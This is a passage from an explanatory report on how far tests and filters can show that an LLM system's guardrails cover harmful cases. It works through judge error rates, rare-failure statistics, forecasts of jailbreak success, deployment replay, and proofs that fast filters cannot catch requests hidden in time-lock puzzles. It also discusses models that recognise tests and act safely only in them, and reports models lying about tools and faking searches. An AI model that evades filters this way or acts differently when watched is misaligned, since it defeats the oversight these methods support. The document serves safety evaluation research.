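| 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 3.4% |
| 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 47% |

If every test would end in harm without guardrails, the measured coverage is 100% minus the share of tests that the judge marks as harmful. The judge's errors make good guardrails look worse and poor ones look better. A true coverage of 99.9% would appear to be 97.4%, and a true coverage of 50% would appear to be 53%.

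A tester who knows u and v can calculate the true share from the reported share m:

f = (m − v) / (1 − u − v)

For good guardrails, the answer depends heavily on v, the share of safe replies the judge wrongly flags. If the judge reports 3.4%, the true share is 1.6% when v is 2%, 1% when v is 2.5%, and 0.4% when v is 3%. The 2.5% estimate comes from only 353 safe replies, so v could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The shop would need people to label thousands of replies to know its judge's error rates well enough.

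The choice of judge also affected the audit of agent benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues replaced their judge with GPT-4.1, the uncovered rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% for email and rose from 37.8% to 43.6% for banking tasks. With either judge, their method found more uncovered cases than asking a model to write unsafe cases did, so that comparison is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

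### What a score of 100% would leave unknown

One of the plain suites in the RACC study had a pairwise score that rounded to 100% on Qwen 2.5. Adding successful attacks could hardly raise that score, although the share of clusters reached rose by 12%. Even a suite that scored 100% on all six criteria would cover only the concepts in the calibration set. The criteria are based on how the model processes a prompt, so they do not measure which reply it will sample or what a downstream component will do with that reply.

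In the benchmark audit, a perfect uncovered rate of zero would mean only that one method of writing cases found nothing that one judge rated unsafe for one agent. A better method might still find something. On drug-related tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the uncovered rate was 4.2% for cases from the simpler method and 18.6% for cases from the full method.

A developer's claim counts as covered once the suite has one relevant prompt for it, so full coverage doesn't mean the claims are true. Moshood and colleagues found counterexamples to six of the nine covered claims that a model could contradict by complying with a prompt. They observed no counterexample to the other three, but don't call them verified. A developer can also raise its coverage score by claiming less, because nobody has to test behaviour left out of the system card.

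All three methods could miss the shop's currency error. A refund request for an order paid in yen may not activate any safety feature. The model that writes new test cases may never write one that mixes two currencies, and the developer's system card contains no claims about the shop's refund filter.

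## What can finished tests say about failures nobody has seen?

Suppose the shop tests its assistant with 3,000 conversations drawn at random from the requests it expects, and none ends in harm. The guardrails may still have gaps, but the clean result limits how often ordinary customers can run into them.

### No failures in n tests

Let π be the probability that a conversation ends in harm. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of π at which that chance is only 5%:

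(1 − π)^n = 0.05, which gives π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this bound for small clinical trials in which no patient has the side effect being studied. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends using 3/n when n is above 30. Its advice is for surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, or who read reports in which none occurred.

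For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. A service that answers ten million requests a day could have up to 10,000 failures a day and still be compatible with that result. Lower rates would hardly ever show up in the tests:

| True failure rate | Failures per day in ten million requests | Chance that all 3,000 tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 97% |
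| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 | 99.97% |

To lower the bound to one failure a day, the service would need 30 million tests without a failure, as many as the requests it gets in three days.

The best judge in the ASTRAL study missed 9% of harmful replies, so using it would raise the bound from 3/n to about 3.3/n. That judge would also wrongly flag around 75 of the 3,000 conversations even if none was harmful, and the shop could call the result clean only after people had checked all 75.

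The bound applies only to requests like the ones in the sample. Tests from a published benchmark don't provide one for the shop's customers, and no random sample provides one for an adversary who picks requests because they get past the guardrails.

### Estimating how much is still new

The 3/n rule requires a clean record. Most testers find some failures, fix them and then want to know how much of the traffic is of a kind they have never tested. The total probability of the kinds not yet seen is the missing mass. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it, which he credited to Alan Turing:

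number of kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

Suppose the shop sorts 2,000 test conversations by kind of request:

| Times seen | Kinds | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 60 | 60 |
| Twice | 25 | 50 |
| Three times or more | 40 | 1,890 |

The estimate is 60/2,000, or 3%. If the shop handles 100,000 conversations a month, about 3,000 of them will be of kinds it has never tested.

This works because each conversation can be compared with all the others. Exactly 60 of the 2,000, or 3%, are of a kind that doesn't occur among the other 1,999, so the next conversation should be of a new kind about as often.

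A common way to estimate the number of unseen kinds is to square the number seen once and divide by double the number seen twice, which here gives 60² / (2 × 25) = 72. By that estimate, the shop has seen only 125 of about 197 kinds, or 63%, although those 125 make up 97% of its conversations.

Both figures are uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of kinds. With probability 1 − γ, the estimate from N tests differs from the true missing mass by at most

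1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 11 percentage points, so the shop can guarantee only that its missing mass is below about 14%. It would need about 260,000 tests to reduce the margin to one percentage point. The actual error is probably much smaller, since the guarantee has to hold for even the worst-case distribution.

### Missing mass in software testing

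In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought the estimate into software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many animals belong to species they have not yet caught. He applied it to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of partly random inputs and runs the software on each. He defined an input's "species" as the path it took through the code and whether the software crashed.

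In one example, he ran a fuzzer on a widely used image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths and no crashes. It had taken 447 of those paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 447/63.6 million, or seven in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

An undiscovered crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input reveals such a crash is at most the chance that it reveals a new species. If the inputs were independent, the lack of crashes alone would give a far lower bound of 3/63.6 million, or about one in 20 million. Good and Turing's estimate is therefore the weaker bound when testing has found no crashes. But it also works after testers have found failures, and it shows how much behaviour they have not yet exercised.

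The estimate assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. Many fuzzers instead build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. STELLAR's search is similar, building new messages from those that came closest to failure. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* reports that estimators made for random testing substantially understate the risk in this kind of fuzzing. An engineer who relies on them might stop testing too early, when it would take orders of magnitude longer to reach the acceptable risk.

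A different error arises when one test covers many things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program whose first run passes through 23 blocks of code. Each block has then been seen once in one test, so the formula gives a "probability" of 23. They instead count the tests that contain at least one block seen only once, which can never exceed the number of tests. On real programs, this method's median error was one fifth of the older method's. A shop that labels each conversation by language, product and type of request should count the same way, because one unusual conversation can introduce several new labels.

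### A bound on undiscovered defects

A fuzzer's inputs are a poor guide to how people use a program. In July 2026, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas applied the same formula to reports from people who try software before its release (*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*). If s defects are each reported exactly once among n reports, they propose s/n as an upper bound on the probability that a user meets a defect nobody has reported. A defect that many users meet gets many reports, so the developer doesn't need a separate estimate of how people use the program.

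The estimate depends on what n counts. Suppose the shop's 2,000 conversations include 12 failures of five kinds, two of which occurred only once. Dividing those two by the 12 failures gives 17%, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Dividing them by all 2,000 conversations gives 0.1%, the estimated chance that the next conversation will contain a new kind of failure. In Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's simulations, every observation is an encounter with a defect, so n counts only failures, as in the 17% estimate. To estimate the share of users affected, a developer also has to count the users who had no trouble.

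Calling s/n a "bound" also overstates the result. The proof shows that s/n is at least as high as the true value on average, but it can fall below the true value in a single sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, s/n averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but s/n was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. With 50 reports, that share was 57%. A 95% bound would have to be at least as high as the true value in 95% of samples. The formula also gives zero whenever no defect appears exactly once, even if the sample is small.

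Some defects are hidden behind others. If a crash on the payment page stops 30% of customers, none of them can run into a defect on the next page. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that s/n describes the software only in its current state, and that such a hidden defect can't affect more users than the crash does. Once the shop repairs the crash, a defect on the next page could therefore affect up to 30% of customers, and the old reports don't mention it. Loosening an output filter can also expose hidden defects, because replies that the filter used to block then reach the payment system.

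### How often is not how bad

Missing mass measures how often new kinds will appear, but not how much harm they will do. The shop's missing mass would be 3% whether its 3,000 untested conversations a month were all harmless questions about gift wrapping or included ten that emptied a customer's account.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, define a version that weights each kind by its consequences:

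the sum of P(x) × w(x) over all kinds x seen fewer than τ times

Here P(x) is how often kind x occurs, w(x) is how much harm it does, and τ is the number of examples a tester wants of each kind. With τ = 1 and every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary missing mass. The weighted version measures the right quantity, but nobody can assign a weight to a kind of failure they haven't thought of. The shop can still limit its losses through its payment system. If that system never pays out more than €40 per conversation, the shop can lose at most €120,000 a month in refunds from 3,000 untested conversations, and probably far less.

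The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. If the shop uses ten broad kinds, such as "refund" and "delivery", it will have seen each many times, and its estimated missing mass will be zero. If it counts every distinct wording as a kind, nearly all 2,000 conversations will be unique, and the estimate will be close to 100%. Pal and colleagues found the same effect in data from movement sensors worn by two people. When they divided 14 activities further by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, the number of kinds rose to 78, and the share of the data with too few examples rose too. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

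These datasets are small, so the 95% can't be treated as typical of other systems. A reported missing mass also means little without the list of kinds used to calculate it. A division into kinds is useful if requests of the same kind usually have the same result, but the ASTRAL experiments suggest that such a division is hard to find for language models.

### Forecasting the worst request

Passing a test once is little evidence of how likely the same request is to fail next time. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each test request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior, and use the highest values to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

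They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. For many distributions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and rare extremes, predicts a nearly straight line at the top end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The score that one request in n exceeds is then

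ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and reversing the conversion turns it back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Here is an example with invented numbers. Among 1,000 test messages, the highest elicitation probability is one in 1,000, or 10^−3. The tenth highest is one in 10,000, or 10^−4, and the others lie on the line between them. A tenfold increase in rarity, from one message in 100 to one in 1,000, has changed the exponent from −4 to −3, which is a factor of 0.75. On a straight line, the same factor applies to every further tenfold increase:

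| Number of messages | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 10^−3, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.25, or 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.69, or 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.27, or 1 in 18 |

No message in the test came close to failing regularly, but among a million messages the shop should expect one that fails about once in 18 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000 others, up to 900 times as many. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and for comparison they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

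| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through top ten | Average error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a given probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. The errors look large partly because most experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful text, which was often extremely small. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, while forecasts using the normal distribution were too low in 72%.

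In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replies to each request and searched them for telltale words. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The method uses only ten data points, so a different test sample can give a noticeably different forecast. It also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues note that adversaries may adapt their requests to the model. A large service with ten million requests a day would receive about 3,300 times as many requests on its first day as a test of 3,000, so the forecast must extrapolate far beyond the tested range.

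To apply the method to a complete system, the shop would count only the harmful replies that get past its filters. It would need at least ten requests that produce such a reply in the samples. If an input filter blocks a request every time, the elicitation probability is exactly zero and the score is minus infinity, so the request can't help estimate the slope of the line.

### When the forecast is too high or too low

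*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, finds that this method's forecast is typically too high, which is the safer direction, but can be too low if the tests miss a rare kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give a detailed version of this analysis in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and identify three main sources of error.

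One source of error is where the method places the points on the line. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as the score that about one request in 1,000 exceeds, but in a given sample the true rate may be one in 300 or one in 5,000. On the logarithmic scale used for the fit, the highest scores are on average rarer than the method assumes, so the line is too steep and the forecast too high. With ten points, the forecast is too high on average however far it extrapolates, whatever the model.

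The true tail may also be curved. The forecast is too high if the highest scores grow more slowly than a straight line, and too low if they grow faster. Whether and how the tail curves depends on the model and the requests.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test sample is missing a whole kind of message. Suppose one message in 5,000 is of a kind that nearly always gets past the shop's guardrails. A sample of 1,000 messages has an 82% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only the other messages. Yet about 20 of every 100,000 real messages will be of the dangerous kind. A better formula for the line can't solve this if the scores of ordinary messages carry no information about the rare ones.

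Schwarzer and Niekum also checked the forecast on real user messages labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Testers therefore can't rely on the tendency to forecast too high, which Jones and colleagues observed on generated requests, as a safety margin.

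The proposed remedy is to train the model itself until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A lighter version, which changes the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error on the toxic messages by a factor of 3.2.

However, making a model's risk easier to forecast doesn't necessarily make the model safer. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out the part of the method that stops the model from becoming riskier, and also kept the split between test and deployment messages fixed, the forecasts' squared error in the password game fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, so they recommend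 checking trained models with measurements that the training didn't use.

### A cascade and an assumed share of attackers

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often attackers get past a model's safeguards across all of a service's traffic. Like the methods that divide a rare event into steps, it multiplies several moderate probabilities.

The program converts each reply into a list of numbers, taken from the internal activations of the guardrail model Llama Guard 3, and scores how close the reply lies to known failures. It keeps the closest tenth, generates new samples that are at least as close, and repeats this until it reaches the failure region. If it keeps a tenth three times and 30% of the last samples are in the failure region, the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%.

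A reply can be close to known failures without being a failure itself, so the program corrects its estimate. Suppose people label some examples and find that 80% of the replies in the region are real failures, and that the region contains 60% of all real failures. The program then multiplies the estimate by 0.8/0.6, which raises it from 0.03% to 0.04%.

The overall failure rate is

η × the success rate of attacks

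where η is the share of traffic that comes from attackers. This is the same product as α × σ in Amer and colleagues' lower bound on losses. In the experiments, automated attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 5 to 25% of the time at each turn. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker, that makes 500 to 2,500 failures a day in ten million requests. If one in 100 does, it makes ten times as many. Wang and colleagues assume η rather than measure it, so an error in η carries over in full to the result.

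The assumed share, η, also makes these failures rare. A few hundred ordinary attempts are enough to measure an attack that succeeds 5 to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues calculated their reference values this way, multiplying the measured success rate by η. Their estimates were within 2.6% of the reference values on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. This shows that the cascade can reproduce a known answer, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that succeed once in a million attempts, for which no reference exists.

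The correction also has to fit the attack. With a different type of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%. New labelled examples reduced the error to 2.9%, but testers can label only attacks that someone has already tried.

If the method's assumptions hold, it mathematically guarantees at least a 95% chance that the cascade's estimate is no more than 20 times too high. It sets no similar limit on how far the estimate can be too low, which is the error a company deciding whether to release a model has more reason to fear.

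### Replaying past conversations

A company that already has a model in use can test the next one on what users really ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a random user message, and had the next model write the reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the rates of misbehaviour as forecasts and later compared them with the rates in real use. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four models.

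Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, along with the rate for GPT-5.2, the model before it in the study:

| Behaviour | Forecast | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
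| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for this model. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that responded differently. They calculate that with a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

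Assuming that nothing will change takes much less work than replay. Replay's forecasts were closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but they were no better overall by the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance. Replay was more useful when behaviour changed. Rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and replay came closer in eight of those. Across three releases, it also predicted the direction of these large changes in 12 of 13 comparisons, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts predicted it in seven. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not made entirely in advance, because the researchers improved the simulation after the model's release, though before they looked at the results.

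Replay can test only what past users asked. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times among about 700,000 replies. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds that occur in more than roughly 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. In a service with ten million replies a day, a new kind could therefore occur 280 times a day without the audit revealing it.

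The sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests sent through OpenAI's developer interface. A shop that builds its assistant on an OpenAI model would normally use that interface, so these forecasts don't cover its customers. The shop could replay its own logs instead. Outsiders without logs can use public chats, such as those in the WildChat dataset. Forecasts made with WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for OpenAI's recent data.

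Tools are harder to replay than text. To see what a new model would do with a customer's order, the shop would have to restore the order database to its earlier state, and it can't let an untested model issue real refunds. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. When the imitating model had only basic information, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to other services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

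### Tests that the model recognises

All of these estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that can distinguish tests from use might refuse a request in a test and comply with the same request from a customer.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are. They gave complete conversations with GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from real use or from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was being tested and for discussion of how someone would check or grade its work.

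| Source of the conversation | Labelled a test | Reasoning mentions a test | Reasoning about checks or grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Scheming means secretly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means gaming how a task is graded. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or instructions to save the answer under a certain file name.

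Recognition can do great damage to a statistical bound. Suppose a model recognises a share d of the tests, always behaves safely in those, and behaves normally in the rest. Only (1 − d) × n tests then carry any information, and the bound on its failure rate in real use becomes

3 / ((1 − d) × n)

Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without a failure, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. If it recognised 5% of them as tests, the bound hardly changes. If it recognised 99%, only the other 30 count and the bound rises to about 10%, or up to a million failures a day in ten million requests.

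This is a worst case, and the study doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. The separate copy saw whole conversations and had instructions to look for tests, whereas a model in use has other things to do. A model may also recognise a test without changing what it does. But Williams and colleagues found that the model's thoughts about being tested or graded seemed to affect its decisions more often in tests for scheming and reward hacking than in replayed conversations. Checking written reasoning may also miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

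A fixed list of forbidden phrases treats a test message and a customer's message alike, so the problem concerns the model behind the guardrails, and perhaps guardrails that are themselves language models. To measure the effect, the shop could put the same harmful request into a typical test prompt and into a copy of a real customer conversation, and compare how often the request succeeds in each.

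Replayed conversations mostly lack the signs that reveal a test, but few of them contain the rare and dangerous requests that testers worry about most. Testers usually have to write those requests themselves, and the models in this study identified nearly all purpose-built tests as tests.

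## Can complete coverage be proved?

Tests cover only some cases, and a model may detect that it is being tested. A mathematical proof could cover every case, including those nobody has thought of. The certificates for conversations were a step towards this, but they covered only messages within a few character edits of a reference message.

Whether a proof is possible depends on how much the system can do. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter that is much weaker than the model behind it can work for every possible model. But the shop can prove that its assistant never refunds more than a customer paid, because a few lines of code in the payment system enforce that limit.

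### Prompts that no fast filter can tell apart

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that it is not always possible to build an efficient filter for a model without access to its internals. A revised version appeared at a machine learning conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026).

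In complexity theory, a program is usually called efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The main theorem about input filters concerns faster programs. If the model takes about t steps per token, the theorem applies to filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number below 1. For example, if the model takes a million steps and ε is 0.5, the filter must take fewer than 1,000. Real guard models are also usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a large one would add delay and cost.

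Harmful and harmless prompts are computationally indistinguishable if every filter within the time limit blocks both at nearly the same rate. The prompts can still differ, and a slower program may be able to tell them apart. An encrypted message differs from a string of random characters, for example, but no feasible program can tell which is which without the key.

Coverage is limited when a filter blocks harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate. If the two rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, a filter that blocks 1% of the harmless prompts stops at most 1.1% of the harmful ones. To stop 99% of the harmful prompts, it would have to block at least 98.9% of the harmless ones.

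### The argument for input filters

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, the sender picks two large prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and picks another number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder after squaring r t times and dividing by n. As far as anyone knows, a person who has only r and n must do the squarings one after another, and extra processors don't help. The sender knows p and q, and can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

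With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender instead divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the shortcut is still quick, but the squarings take as long as the sender wants.

The argument then has four steps:

1. Take any model M and any source of harmless prompts, as long as those prompts vary enough.
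2. Build a second model, M′, that replies as M does but also checks each prompt for a locked request. If it finds one, it unlocks the request and answers it.
3. Show that an adversary can quickly produce prompts that carry a locked harmful request and look like ordinary ones.
4. M′ has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter does not, so the filter can't tell these prompts from harmless ones.

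The first step works only if prompts vary enough for someone to hide something in them. If customers could choose only from ten fixed messages, the proof would fail. M′ and M give the same replies to almost all harmless prompts, so testing M′ with ordinary customer requests would almost never reveal the difference.

*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Gluch, explains why the theorem concerns only filters weaker than the model. A filter as capable as the model could replace it, and someone would then have to make sure that the filter was safe. The theorem does not rule out an equally powerful filter, but it does not show that one would work.

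Ball and colleagues prove related results for other settings:

| Setting | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter, main theorem | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles and one-way functions |
| Input filter, model and adversary share a secret key | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions |
| Input filter, model has a public key | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption |
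| Output filter | All polynomial-time filters, even ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The second and third results rule out stronger filters than the main theorem does, but only if the model cooperates with the adversary. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. It applies if the hidden request can survive every edit the filter may make.

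### Harm that takes longer to recognise

An output filter has more information than a filter that reads only the prompt, because it also reads the reply. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, a filter with access to the order record can detect that €400 is too much to refund for a €40 kettle. Their theorem concerns replies whose harm is hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers to cut costs.

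The proof represents harm as a function that gives each reply a score, with zero for harmless. Neither the model nor the filter can look up this score while the system is running, although the filter may have been trained on examples. For any model M with enough variety in its replies, the proof constructs a model M′ and a harm function such that no polynomial-time filter can distinguish M′'s harmful replies from M's safe ones.

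The proof works because computing the harm score involves a puzzle that takes longer to solve than the filter is allowed to run. The filter does have more information than the harm function. As *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes, the harm function takes only the reply as input, while the filter also receives the prompt.

Ball and colleagues choose the definition of harm as well as the model, so their proof shows only that some kinds of harm are impossible to filter. They conclude that the only way to judge how harmful an output is, ultimately, is to carry it out in the world. That may be true of some business plans, but it is clearly possible to judge how harmful the €400 refund would be without issuing it.

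### The cryptographic assumptions after autumn 2026

The squaring puzzle is secure only if nobody can quickly find the prime factors of n, an assumption the widely used RSA encryption system also relies on. That assumption became less certain in early December 2026, when *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had told US agencies about discoveries that affect some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new and valid discovery but would not name the affected algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

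*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the discovery affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. If the discovery includes a fast way to factor n, a filter could use the sender's shortcut, and the proof based on squaring would no longer work. As of 5 December, nobody had published enough detail to tell whether it does.

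Researchers have also built time-lock puzzles from a version of learning with errors, the problem of solving equations that contain small random errors. It is part of lattice cryptography, which cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some lattice problems. Woollacott (2026), in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, reports that the British agency considers the work no threat to the new generation of encryption. That assessment did not cover time-lock puzzles, but it gives no reason to think that the lattice versions are broken.

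It is less clear how easily the proof could switch to other time-lock puzzles. In 2025, Ball and colleagues left open whether the main theorem works with any time-lock puzzle. The 2026 version describes the conversion as easy if one-way functions exist, but its detailed construction still uses squaring.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not affect these assumptions. The hypothesis was that a certain logic problem takes exponential time, whereas the theorems assume there are problems that filters can't solve in polynomial time. An algorithm can be much faster than exponential and still slower than polynomial.

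At least one version of the result holds even if all this cryptography fails. If the model and the adversary share a secret key as long as the request, they can hide one request perfectly without any unproved assumption. The main theorem is more worrying because its model needs no shared secret and answers anyone who sends a suitable prompt. However, that theorem depends on the assumption now in doubt.

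### From a possible model to a deployed one

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that the results "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system". This overstates the main theorem, which proves that every model has a modified version that fast filters can't protect. Marinov and Fitzgerald write that the theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model is already vulnerable, because the modified version is a newly built wrapper around the original.

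The theorem also gives no failure rate. The shop's filter might stop 10% of harmful requests or 99.9%, and the theorem would be true either way. It rules out a guarantee from the filter's maker that the filter will work with any model a customer connects to it.

Ball and colleagues admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. Their example is a 2016 attack on programs that manage money on the Ethereum network. The attacker stole more than $60 million through a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case.

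They also tested two small filters from 2024 with 1,097 known attack prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through and ShieldGemma 79%. These are ordinary classification errors that would occur even if the theorem were false. Variants inspired by the theorem raised Llama Guard's figure to between 66% and 88%, which is better evidence that a filter's limited computing power matters in practice. For ShieldGemma, its figure with the variants ranged from 78% to 92%.

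Ball and colleagues prove that external filters that use little compute can't protect every model. Their theorems don't show that a filter using more compute would succeed, and they don't rule out a low-compute check that prevents one particular kind of harm. The theorems therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that companies must spend at least as much on safety as on capability.

### Can a filter decide what a program will do?

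*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an older argument that does not rely on cryptography. It applies Rice's theorem (1953) to a filter that must decide whether a program written by a model is permissible. The theorem implies that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

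No filter can always tell whether a program pays a refund twice, because the question is undecidable. Suppose a filter could. Someone could then take any program that makes no payments and add two refund payments after its last step. The new program would pay twice exactly when the original finishes, so the filter could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

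Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, inputs and outputs. A program with b bits of memory has at most 2^b possible states. If it receives no new input or random numbers, after that many steps it has either finished or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat forever. So in principle a checker can always get an answer, but 1,000 bytes of memory already allow about 10^2,408 states.

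For bounded systems, the general problem is decidable but can be far too slow to solve, though many particular cases are easy. If the shop stops every program after 1,000 steps, it can run a program in an isolated copy of the system and observe what it does with a given input. A filter can also refuse any program it can't verify, so it doesn't have to decide every case, but it will then block some safe programs.

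Glukhov and colleagues give a second argument that does apply to replies of limited length. If the user and the model might share a code that the filter doesn't know, any permitted reply could stand for a forbidden one. The filter would then have to block all replies to stop forbidden content in every form.

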